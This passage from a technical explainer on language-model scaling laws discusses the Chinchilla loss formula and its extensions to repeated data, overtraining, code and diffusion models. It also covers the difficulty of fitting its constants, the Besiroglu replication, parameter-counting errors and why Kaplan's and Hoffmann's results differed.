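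The same flatness makes the exact optimum hard to find. Runs near the optimum differ in loss by less than the noise, so most of the information about its position comes from runs farther away, where the shape of the fitted curve matters more. Small budgets help because the loss rises more steeply around the optimum. At 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a model only 22% too large raises the loss by 0.0026 nats, whereas at Gopher's budget it would have to be 63% too large to do the same. But a developer who relies on small runs has to extrapolate. Gopher's budget is 192 times the largest IsoFLOP budget, and over that range the difference between a = 0.46 and a = 0.50 changes the recommended size by 23%.

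A few thousandths of a nat can still be worth money, because the reducible loss falls slowly with compute. A perfectly allocated run could match the predicted loss of the 70-billion-parameter model with about 9% less compute. Matching a 280-billion-parameter model would take only about a third of the compute, which is why correcting Gopher's allocation was such a large improvement.

### How developers choose now

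By 2024, Meta was using IsoFLOP profiles rather than the additive formula to size its largest Llama 3 model. Its researchers trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters at compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations and fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget. The best number of tokens grew as C^0.53, where C is the compute budget. For the planned 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, this fit gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta built a model with 405 billion parameters. The additive formula with the 2022 constants would have given about 273 billion parameters and 23 trillion tokens. Those constants come from a different model design trained on different text, so they may not apply to Llama 3, but they imply that Meta's choice raised the loss by less than 0.001 nats.

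Developers often make a model smaller than the compute-optimal size if many people will use it. The smaller model has a higher loss than a compute-optimal one trained with the same compute, but it takes less compute to run. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter, according to Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*. Some developers also use extra compute when they run the model, for instance to generate several answers to a question. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* argues that if this compute counts towards the budget, training on far more than 20 tokens per parameter can become optimal.

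Data per parameter has risen steeply as a result. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the growth at 3.1 times per year since 2022, with recent models at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. These figures count only active parameters, and for mixture-of-experts models that choice makes an enormous difference:

| Model | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per parameter in total |
|---|---|---|
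| Chinchilla (2022) | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 400 | 22 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 484 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4, largest model (2026) | 673 | 21 |

The last column stays near 20, but this is probably a coincidence, because training compute depends on the active parameters. Nor should we read the middle column as a measure of deliberate overtraining. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) extends the additive formula to mixture-of-experts models by adding two terms for sparsity, S, which is higher when each token uses a smaller part of the network:

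L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + j/((1−S)^δ · N^γ)

N is the total number of parameters here, and c, j, λ, δ and γ are further constants. Model size now interacts with sparsity, but the data term is still separate. In the fitted formula, greater sparsity raises the optimal total number of parameters and lowers the optimal number of active ones. With fewer active parameters, the same compute can train the model on more tokens, so some of the rise in tokens per active parameter would be optimal even for a developer who cared only about training.

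Developers of sparse models run their own scaling experiments to choose model size. For *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI held the number of active parameters fixed and varied the number of experts (sub-networks). Sparsity here means the total number of experts divided by the number in use. To reach a validation loss of 1.5, a model with a sparsity of 48 needed 1.69 times less compute than one with a sparsity of 8, and 1.15 times less than one with 32. Adding experts kept lowering the loss but also made the infrastructure more complicated, so the team chose 48. The final model has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its successor, K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

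The compute needed to run the model also influenced the rest of Kimi K2's design. In tests at four compute budgets, doubling the number of attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another, lowered the validation loss by 0.5% to 1.2%. The team decided against it because it would have raised the compute needed to run the model on texts of 128,000 tokens by 83%. They also treated good text as scarce, and had a language model rephrase some of their best material to get more out of it. The derivation above ignores this scarcity, since it assumes that a developer with enough compute can always train on more fresh tokens.

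Model size affects more than loss, so two models with the same loss may not be equally useful. DeepSeek's largest V4 model does much better than the smaller V4 model on tests of factual knowledge, and the *DeepSeek-V4* report attributes this to larger models' greater capacity to retain knowledge.

Some developers still fit a formula to the whole loss surface. OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open language models, trained models of 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026) fits the additive formula to the smaller models and uses it to predict the losses of the largest. The root-mean-square error was 0.0174 nats, against 0.0056 for a formula in which model size and data interact. The paper uses the second formula to estimate how the lowest achievable loss falls as compute increases.

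## What other questions is the formula used to answer?

The calculation of the best model size assumes that fresh text is unlimited and that only training uses compute. Neither assumption is true for many developers. Researchers have adapted the additive formula to such cases by keeping the floor, the size term and the data term but changing what goes into them, or by adding terms, as in the mixture-of-experts formula above. Others fit the original formula to a new kind of data or model and compare the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Some of these uses depend much more than others on the formula being right.

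### Text that the model reads more than once

In the original formula, D counts tokens that the model reads once. A developer who is short of text can go through it several times, and each pass is called an epoch, but a repeated token should teach the model less than a new one. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, therefore replaced N and D with effective amounts:

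L = E + A/N′^α + B/D′^β

Let U be the number of unique tokens and R the number of repetitions, so that R = 0 for a single epoch. They assumed that each repetition is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. The values then form a geometric series, which they approximated by:

D′ = U + U · R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

The constant R\* sets how quickly the value fades. With few repetitions, D′ is close to the total number of tokens read. With many, it levels off at (1 + R\*) times U. Their fit gave R\* ≈ 15.4, which implies the following values:

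| Epochs | Worth in epochs of fresh text | Average worth of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.73 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 6.62 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 15.2 | 0.36 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 | 0 |

N′ has the same form. It starts from the compute-optimal model size for U unique tokens, which is about one parameter for every 20 tokens. Parameters beyond that count for progressively less, with a decay constant of 5.3. With 10 billion unique tokens, for example, the compute-optimal size is about 510 million parameters, and a model ten times that size counts as having only 2.7 billion. Muennighoff and colleagues introduced N′ because additivity can't hold in extreme cases. Nine billion extra parameters can't help a model trained on a single token as much as one trained on a billion. Their formula still has two terms, but it is no longer additive because the size term now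 depends on the amount of unique text.

They trained more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters, and fitted the two new constants to 182 of the runs. The original formula, with repeated tokens counted as new, explained only 14% of the variation in loss (R² = 0.14), and the modified one explained 78%. Repeating the data for up to about four epochs barely raised the loss. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion. The modified formula also implied that a developer with limited text and extra compute should increase the number of epochs slightly faster than the number of parameters. In a test with 25 billion unique tokens, a model sized this way had 27% fewer parameters than one sized by the original formula and reached a lower loss.

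D′ never falls as R grows, so in this formula another pass over the text can never do harm. In reality it can. Muennighoff and colleagues left runs of this kind out of the fit where they could identify them, and the formula greatly underestimated the loss of models trained for 44 epochs. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, count every token at full value instead and add a penalty for repetition:

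L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G · (R·N/U)^p

G and p are further constants. The penalty grows with the number of repetitions and shrinks as the number of unique tokens per parameter rises. This form fitted their runs more closely than the effective-data form did.

Chai and Xiong also measured the value of repeated tokens without a fitted formula, by finding how much fresh text gave a model of the same size the same loss. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one at four to five epochs when the total was at most 20 tokens per parameter, and at about ten epochs when it was 300. With R\* at 15.4, the formula puts that point at about 25 epochs. Part of the difference probably arises because N′ accounts for some of the harm from repetition. When Muennighoff and colleagues let only the data lose value, R\* was 2.9, which moves the halfway point to between five and six epochs. We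 should be wary of reading R\* on its own as the number of times a text can usefully be repeated, because its value depends on the rest of the formula.

The safe number of epochs also depends on the model's size. When training on a billion unique tokens, Chai and Xiong found the lowest loss at about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters and at about 4 for one with 2 billion. Four epochs is a reasonable default, but it may be too many for a large model with little text.

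Some developers can buy more data. *Practical Scaling Laws* covers this case with a formula that has a separate term for overfitting, and with a single budget for both data and compute. When data is free, the best split is the usual compute-optimal one. As data becomes more expensive, the best plan shifts toward a smaller dataset and more epochs.

### Models that many people will use

Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model for longer, and Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out how much smaller it should be. They reversed the original problem: instead of fixing the compute and minimising the loss, they fixed the loss and minimised the total compute,

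6ND + 2N·D_use

where D_use is the number of tokens the model will process over its lifetime, at about 2N operations each. N and D have to satisfy E + A/N^α + B/D^β = ℓ, where ℓ is the target loss. Setting the derivatives to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier for the target, gives:

α · A/N^α = (1 + D_use/(3D)) · β · B/D^β

If the model will never be used, this is the condition for the ordinary compute-optimal model. If it will process three times as many tokens in use as in training, the bracket equals 2, and α times the size term should be twice β times the data term. The developer therefore trains a smaller model, which has a larger size term, and compensates with more data. The equations have no closed-form solution, so Sardana and colleagues solved them numerically.

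If a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and expects to run it on 10 trillion tokens, a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data minimizes total compute. It takes 29% more compute to train than the larger model but 55% less to run, which reduces the total by 28%. The change is small when the model will get little use. For the quality of a compute-optimal 7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens of use, the best choice is a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 1.18 times as much data.

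Counting operations understates the advantage of small models, because hardware is much less efficient when it generates text one token at a time. Sardana and colleagues assumed that generation uses 1% of a chip's capacity and training uses 50%. Over 2 trillion tokens of use, a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model takes 1.3% more operations than the best alternative of equal quality, but costs 36% more.

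These calculations require the developer to forecast demand before training starts. They also use the additive formula to predict the loss of models trained on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it almost entirely to runs with fewer than about 100.

### Training far past the optimum

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested predictions in this range. They rewrote the formula in terms of compute and the number of tokens per parameter, M = D/N. Since C = 6ND, the model size is √(C/6M) and the amount of data is √(CM/6). If α = β, substituting these gives:

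L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η)) · C^(−η)

with η = α/2, a = A·6^η and b = B·6^η. (These a and b are not the allocation exponents.) At any fixed M, the reducible loss is a power law in compute, and its exponent is the same for every M. On logarithmic axes, the curves for different ratios are parallel lines, and training past the optimum only shifts the line upward.

This version makes the effect of overtraining easy to calculate. If a developer multiplies the best ratio of tokens to parameters by k and keeps compute fixed, the reducible loss rises by a factor of (k^η + k^(−η))/2. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted α = β ≈ 0.35, so η is about 0.175. If the best ratio is 20, going to 640 raises the reducible loss by 19%. Matching the compute-optimal model's loss at 640 tokens per parameter takes about 2.7 times the compute, and the resulting model is 29% as large.

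Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models on three collections of text, with 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They fitted the four constants to five small runs: four models of 11 to 411 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, and the smallest one again at 320. From these they predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 per parameter, to within 0.7%. The error was also 0.7% for a 6.9-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter. The 1.4-billion-parameter run took 300 times as much compute as the five small runs together, but choosing good settings for the small runs also required a search over 435 models. Runs at 5 tokens per parameter did not follow the trend, and the loss on computer code was often hard to predict for models trained on filtered English web pages.

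They then went from loss to test scores, with a second formula for the average error rate on 17 tasks:

error = ε − k · e^(−γL)

Here ε, k and γ are fitted constants. Chaining the two formulas predicted the average error of the 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 0.05%. This accuracy required small runs that used more compute, because leaving a single 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit raised the prediction error to 10.6%. Predictions for individual tasks were much worse. They were off by between 26% and 82% for HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

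Sardana and colleagues were less encouraging about extrapolation. They trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters, with 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss never stopped falling, even for the 150-million-parameter model at a ratio of 10,000, so small models do keep improving. But when they fitted the additive formula to wider and wider ranges of the ratio, its constants changed a great deal:

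| Runs in the fit | α | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens per parameter | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Up to 250 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| Up to 500 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| All runs | 0.18 | 0.24 | 1.45 |

If the formula were exactly right, the rows would differ only by noise. The first fit also overstates how much extra data helps. It predicts that training on a trillion tokens instead of 20 billion lowers the loss by about 0.47 nats for a model of any size, compared with 0.29 for the fit to all the runs. No fit matched the long runs of the 150-million-parameter model well, and Sardana and colleagues concluded that the formula may not be flexible enough to cover both small and large models.

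The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Sardana and colleagues also found nearly parallel lines for ratios between 20 and 500 tokens per parameter. Gadre and colleagues included one heavily overtrained run in their fit, which constrained the curve at high ratios, whereas the fit in the first row of the table used no run beyond 100. A developer who plans to overtrain a model should likewise include an overtrained run in the fit, rather than take constants from runs near the optimum. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter, which is far outside the range of the 2022 fit.

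### Code and diffusion models

Since 2025, researchers have also used the formula to ask whether other kinds of data and model need a different balance. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models of 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens of computer code, and fitted:

L = 0.219 + 534.4/N^0.485 + 76.1/D^0.298

The floor is much lower than for ordinary text, because code is repetitive and follows strict rules. The size term also shrinks much faster than the data term, so most of any new compute should go to data (b = α/(α+β) is 0.62). At 5.4 × 10²¹ operations, these constants give a best ratio of about 200 tokens per parameter, compared with 39 from the 2022 constants for text. Each tenfold increase in compute raises the best ratio by 73% for code and 22% for text, so the gap widens with scale. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model learns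 the common patterns of code early and then needs many more tokens to encounter anything new. They think a shortage of good code helps explain why most models built for programming are small.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, asked the same question about a different way of training. Instead of predicting the next token, a diffusion language model learns to restore a text in which random tokens have been masked, and it can fill in several at once. With models of up to 11 billion parameters, they found:

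L = 2.413 + 798.6/N^0.379 + 4604.9/D^0.378

The two exponents are almost equal, so parameters and data should grow at the same rate, with a and b both about 0.50. IsoFLOP profiles gave 0.51 and 0.49. B is much larger relative to A than in ordinary models, so the best ratio is higher, at a little over 100 tokens per parameter.

Ni and colleagues report that diffusion models need 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended for the same compute. The upper figure is misleading because it comes from dividing the coefficients of two power laws with different exponents, 0.486 and 0.51. At 10²² operations, those laws differ by a factor of only about two. The lower figure is more reliable because it comes from two laws with the same exponent. For a given amount of compute, a diffusion model should therefore have about half as many parameters as an ordinary model and train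 on about twice as many tokens.

That result is for a single pass over the text. Diffusion models seem to gain more from repeated text than autoregressive models do, and *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses the effective-data formula of Muennighoff and colleagues to compare the two. Ni and colleagues fitted their own version, in which too many epochs raise the loss, to more than 20,000 runs. It implies that a 10-billion-parameter model could read a trillion tokens about 1,100 times before its loss began to rise, though relying on that figure would mean extrapolating a very long way.

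Outside language, the results are mixed. *Large Language Model Scaling Laws for Neural Quantum States in Quantum Chemistry* (Knitter, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) fits a floor and two power laws to the errors of networks that estimate the energy of molecules. The fits are loose (R² between 0.40 and 0.68 on logarithmic scales), and the best balance between size and training time varies greatly with the type of network and the measure of error. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (Richman, 2026) fits a floor and one power law at a time for models that predict motor-insurance claims.

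### When the ratio is enough and when the loss matters

Comparing how much data code and text need, like dividing a training budget, depends only on where the loss is lowest, so an error in the floor does no harm. If the true loss is some increasing function of A/N^α + B/D^β, such as its square root plus a floor, every loss that the additive formula predicts from these constants may be wrong, but the best N and D for a given training budget are exactly the same. For the same reason, domains can be compared even though losses on code and ordinary text are not comparable and the diffusion loss is only an upper bound on the usual one.

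Planning for heavy use requires more from the formula. Sardana and colleagues compare a compute-optimal model with a smaller, overtrained one of equal loss, so the formula must correctly predict which pairs of N and D give equal loss, including pairs far from the optimum. Forecasting a test score, or deciding whether another ten epochs are worthwhile, requires knowing the size of the loss or of its change, so an error in the floor, the exponents or the assumption of additivity directly affects the answer.

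Luo and colleagues' experiments on code contain a small test of both kinds of use. They trained three larger models with the same compute, 5.4 × 10²¹ operations, and compared their losses with the formula's predictions:

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37 billion | 0.2657 | 0.2568 |
| 150 | 2.27 billion | 0.2623 | 0.2538 |
| 424 | 1.34 billion | 0.2629 | 0.2585 |

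Of the three models, the formula correctly predicted that the one trained on 150 tokens per parameter would have the lowest loss. But its predicted loss for that model was 3.4% too high, an error nearly twice the difference between the best and worst models, and a more elaborate formula came closer on all three. The Chinchilla formula also put the other two in the wrong order. A developer who chose the 1.34-billion-parameter model because it is cheap to run would have expected a lower loss than from the 6.37-billion-parameter model, and would have got a slightly higher one. Each ratio had only one run, so noise may explain some of that reversal, but the error is in the same direction as the one Sardana and colleagues found, where extra data far past the optimum helped less than the formula predicted.

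## How reliably can the five constants be estimated?

Some of the five constants can be estimated from finished runs much more precisely than others. With a well-chosen set of runs, the standard errors of α and β are about 0.02, and the estimated best ratio of tokens to parameters agrees with estimates from methods that don't use the formula. A and B remain very uncertain, and a small error in E can make a long extrapolation inaccurate. The constants published in 2022 were also affected by two avoidable errors, which Besiroglu and colleagues found two years later.

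### The fitting procedure

Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the constants that bring the predicted losses closest to the measured ones. For each run they took r, the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the measured loss. This is roughly the error as a fraction of the loss, so r = 0.01 means that the prediction is 1% too high. They then scored each r with the Huber loss and added up the scores:

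score = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ · (|r| − δ/2) otherwise

With squared errors, a run that misses by ten times as much counts a hundred times as much, so a few odd runs can pull the fitted curve toward them. The Huber loss grows only in proportion to the error once the error passes a threshold, δ. Hoffmann and colleagues set δ to 0.001, which corresponds to 0.0025 nats at a loss of 2.5. When they tried a larger δ, the formula fit the small runs too closely and predicted larger held-out runs poorly. A smaller δ made no difference.

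No equation gives the best constants directly, so a computer has to search for them. Hoffmann and colleagues used L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that estimates the slope and curvature of the total score and moves downhill in steps. Because it can get stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest, they started it from 4,500 points, covering every combination of five values each of α, β and log E and six each of log A and log B, and kept the best result. Searching over the logarithms of E, A and B keeps all three positive and brings their sizes closer together.

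### Why the search is hard

Videau and colleagues call fitting the five constants surprisingly fragile, even with several hundred runs. The exponents are fractions, while A and B run into the hundreds or thousands. The total score is also nearly flat in some directions, because a change in one constant can offset a change in another.

E and the data term show how this happens. Here is their sum, E + B/D^β, with the 2022 constants and with the ones that Besiroglu and colleagues later fitted:

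| Training tokens | 2022 constants | Refitted constants | Difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2.275 | 2.276 | 0.001 |
| 100 billion | 1.995 | 2.015 | 0.020 |
| 1 trillion | 1.850 | 1.902 | 0.052 |
| Unlimited | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.124 |

A low floor with a slow decline looks much like a higher floor with a faster decline until the amount of data gets large. *Practical Scaling Laws* calls E, the floor, the hardest constant to identify because only the most expensive runs, those with a big model and a lot of data, come near it.

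The data can leave E almost undetermined. *Predict before you train* (2026) applies the formula to models of particle-physics data. The fit put E at the lowest value the search allowed, practically zero, although the lowest achievable loss on the task must be positive. Depending on the fitting criterion, values of E from 0 to about 0.2 were compatible with the runs, because changes in β could compensate for changes in E. The paper gives only an upper limit for E.

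Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, measured the flatness on artificial data without noise, using a formula with unequal exponents (0.465 and 0.155). Around the minimum, the total squared error curved about 3.5 × 10¹¹ times as sharply in the steepest direction as in the flattest. The two flattest directions consisted almost entirely of changes in A and B, so a search can get the exponents nearly right and stop before the other constants are accurate.

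A technique called variable projection avoids this problem. Once α and β are fixed, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares finds the best values of all three exactly. The search then has to cover only α and β. In the same example, this reduced the ratio of curvatures to about 11.

A better algorithm can't help if the runs themselves don't separate the constants. Suppose a developer trains every test model at k tokens per parameter. Then D = kN, and the formula becomes:

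L = E + A/N^α + (B/k^β)/N^β

If every run has the same ratio of tokens to parameters, so that D = kN, and α = β, the last two terms merge into (A + B/k^α)/N^α. The runs then determine the sum in the brackets but not A or B separately, and the fitted formula can't be trusted at any other ratio. The problem is nearly as bad if the exponents are merely close. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, worked out how widely the ratios need to vary and found that 13 of 24 published sets of runs fell short. The runs of Hoffmann and colleagues, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, easily met the requirement. Kricheli and colleagues also trained about 1,900 small models, and designs whose ratios varied freely predicted held-out losses better than designs restricted to fixed ratios in 97.3% of comparisons.

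### The replication by Besiroglu and colleagues

Hoffmann and colleagues had a good set of runs but did not publish the losses as numbers, so Besiroglu and colleagues recovered them from a scatter plot. Each dot in the plot represents a model. Its position shows the model's size and training compute, and its colour shows the loss. Because the image file stores every dot as a separate object, Besiroglu and colleagues could read off exact positions and colours and convert them back into numbers. The colour scale has 256 shades, so the recovered losses are accurate only to about 0.01 nats.

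They recovered 245 runs and left out five with very high losses, all of which had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. They then fitted the formula to the other 240 with the procedure described above:

| Constant | 2022 value | Refit to 240 runs | Standard error | Refit with the five outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 | 1.89 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 | 463 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 | 0.345 |
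| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 | 12,530 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 | 0.452 |
| a = β/(α+β) | 0.46 | 0.513 | 0.02 | 0.512 |

Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the standard errors by bootstrapping. They drew 240 runs at random from their 240, allowing repeats, and refitted the formula. They did this 4,000 times and measured how much the constants varied. If the 2022 constants were the true ones, the probability of a refit this far from them would be below 10⁻⁴⁸. E and β account for the discrepancy. A, α and B don't differ significantly from their 2022 values, though for B this is only because its estimate is so uncertain.

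They traced the bad fit to two errors. Rounding the published constants, especially β, caused most of the visible misfit, but even the unrounded constants fitted significantly worse than the new ones.

The other error made the search stop before it reached the minimum. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of adding them up. The same constants minimise the sum and the average, but L-BFGS stops when its measured progress becomes very small, and averaging divides that measure by the number of runs. Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the 2022 paper, confirmed this explanation.

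Early stopping also explains why the original paper's interval for the allocation exponent a was strangely narrow, at 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues got an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times as wide. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so matching the published precision would take 50², or 2,500, times as many runs, for a total of 600,000. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. They also bootstrapped, but each search stopped so soon that the constants hardly moved from their starting values.

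Li and colleagues found a similar effect when they refitted the recovered data. A search that started at the 2022 constants ended very close to them, but a search from all 4,500 starting points found a better fit. Barkeshli and colleagues also refitted the formula to the recovered data and got values close to the new ones, with E = 1.817, α = 0.347 and β = 0.367.

### What the new constants change

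We can now repeat the earlier calculation for Gopher's compute, 5.76 × 10²³ operations:

- αA is 167.6 and βB is 762.9. Their ratio, 0.220, raised to the power 1/0.7136 gives G ≈ 0.120.
- a is 0.3658/0.7136 ≈ 0.513, and 9.6 × 10²² raised to that power is about 604 billion.
- N is therefore about 72 billion parameters.
- D is about 1.33 trillion tokens, or 18 per parameter.

The 2022 constants gave 40 billion parameters and 59 tokens per parameter. The new result is close to Chinchilla's actual size and to the 60 to 70 billion parameters from the other two methods. So the three methods in the 2022 paper disagreed mostly because of a faulty fit, and their disagreement isn't evidence against the formula.

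The difference grows with the compute budget. At 10²⁶ operations, the best ratio is 93 tokens per parameter with the old constants and 16 with the new ones, though Besiroglu and colleagues consider anything from 4 to 40 compatible with their fit at this scale. Using the old constants would still have done little harm to a training run, because the loss changes little near the optimum. Under the new constants, choosing 40 billion parameters for Gopher's compute raises the loss by about 0.003 nats.

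Forecasts of the loss are affected more. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.921 nats with the old constants and 1.974 with the new ones, a difference of 0.053 nats. According to the new constants, reaching 1.921 would take about ten times Chinchilla's compute.

Some of the estimates depend on a few outlying runs. Adding five outliers back to the other 240 runs multiplies B by six and raises β from 0.366 to 0.452, but a stays at 0.51. The optimal ratio of tokens to parameters that Besiroglu and colleagues report rises from around 20 to 25.6. B and β move together, and the optimal allocation depends on a combination of constants that the data determine fairly well.

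A more recent study gives a reason to distrust any single fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, developed an algorithm that provably finds the best possible fit, and also finds the range of predictions from all fits that are nearly as good. They tested the usual procedure, with 3,125 starting points, on four published sets of runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data, and its score was between 2% and 180% worse than the best possible one. They also looked for other constants that fitted at least as well as the procedure's, and extrapolated them to 300 times the compute of the largest run. Depending on the set of runs, the most pessimistic of these fits predicted that reaching a given loss would take 14 to 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic one predicted.

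Some of that range may come from searches that stopped early, since Mlodozeniec and Frei also averaged the Huber losses and ran L-BFGS with its default settings. But better searching doesn't remove all of the ambiguity. On an artificial set of runs, two fits within 1% of the best possible score differed by a factor of 75 in the compute they implied.

### Errors in counting parameters

The fit also uses each model's parameter count. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model sizes listed in the 2022 paper don't match the architectures listed beside them. A standard formula for counting parameters gives smaller sizes than reported for all 50 models, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the constants using the reported sizes, the sizes from the standard formula, and the sizes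 from another formula that reproduces most of the reported ones. None of the five constants changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter.

They then distorted the sizes on purpose to see what it would take to change the results:

| Distortion of the model sizes | Effect on the constants | Effect on the best ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply every size by the same number | A changes, α hardly does | Shifts by the same factor at every budget |
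| Add the same number to every size | α moves from 0.199 to 0.481 | Rises or falls with compute |
| Stretch or compress the range of sizes | α changes in inverse proportion | Rises or falls with compute |
| Add random noise | All constants become less certain | Becomes larger and less certain |

The second row covers changes to every model's parameter count, from subtracting about 40 million to adding about 40 million. β and B stayed within their error bars throughout, while E rose from 1.565 to 1.897. α moves so much because the same change affects small models proportionally more than large ones. Adding 40 million parameters almost doubles the smallest model, which had 42 million, but hardly changes the largest, which had about 15 billion. On a logarithmic scale, this moves the small models closer to the large ones while their losses stay the same, so the loss appears to fall more steeply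 with size.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the main Chinchilla results hold up despite sizable errors and that developers can still rely on them. This is convincing for the discrepancies they found. I would be more careful with the second row, which shows that the meaning of α depends on how parameters are counted. With β at 0.366, raising α from 0.199 to 0.481 lowers the allocation exponent a from 0.65 to 0.43, so a developer would switch from putting most new compute into parameters to putting most of it into data.

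An error of this kind can easily happen if the parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out lowers the count by 39% (about 16 million parameters) for the smallest Chinchilla model, but by only about 1% (165 million) for the largest.

### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their parameter counts, and their exponent for the best model size was 0.73, against about 0.50 in the Chinchilla paper. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, tested whether this could explain the difference. They used the additive formula with its fitted constants to generate artificial training curves for models of Kaplan's sizes, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, and analysed the curves without counting embeddings. The exponent was 0.78 with the refitted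 constants and 0.74 with the 2022 ones, so the same formula and constants can produce roughly either paper's exponent.

They checked this by training five tiny models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, looked for the cause with more than 900 training runs on models of up to 901 million parameters. They started with a setup like Kaplan's and corrected it step by step. The last column gives the best model size for Chinchilla's compute:

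| Setup | a | Best model size |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to Kaplan's | 0.835 | 3 trillion |
| Last layer included in the compute | 0.706 | 787 billion |
| Shorter warmup as well | 0.602 | 292 billion |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 183 billion |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 77 billion |

The last layer turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Ignoring it understates the compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest.

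Warmup is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises gradually to its full value. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which is longer than the entire optimal training run for small models. The small models needed extra tokens to get through the warmup, so the optimal amount of data looked too large at small compute budgets and seemed to grow too slowly with compute.

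Tuning also matters, because if all models use the same large batch size, the small ones get only a few hundred updates, probably too few to learn well. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and another optimizer setting separately for each model size, which brought the exponent to within 0.6% of one half.

Kaplan's published exponent of 0.73 already included a correction for batch size, and the uncorrected figure was 0.88. When Porian and colleagues combined their tuned settings with the old warmup and the old way of counting, they got 0.717, close to 0.73. Pearce and Song get a similar number from counting alone. Porian and colleagues have the stronger experiments, with about a thousand times as much compute, and they also show that warmup matters. Both groups find little support for Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation that Kaplan's learning-rate schedules didn't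 match the lengths of the runs. Correcting the schedules changed Porian's exponent by only 0.03.

These errors are all in the inputs to the fit, so a better search algorithm would not have corrected them. They shrink with scale, because the embeddings and the last layer become a negligible share of a large model and a fixed warmup becomes a small part of a long run.

### Is it safer to fit parabolas instead?

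Because of these difficulties, many developers prefer IsoFLOP profiles, which only require fitting a parabola for each compute budget. Czech and colleagues argue that this is a mistake. They generated noiseless losses from the additive formula, with model sizes centred exactly on the best one at every budget, and fitting parabolas still gave the wrong answer.

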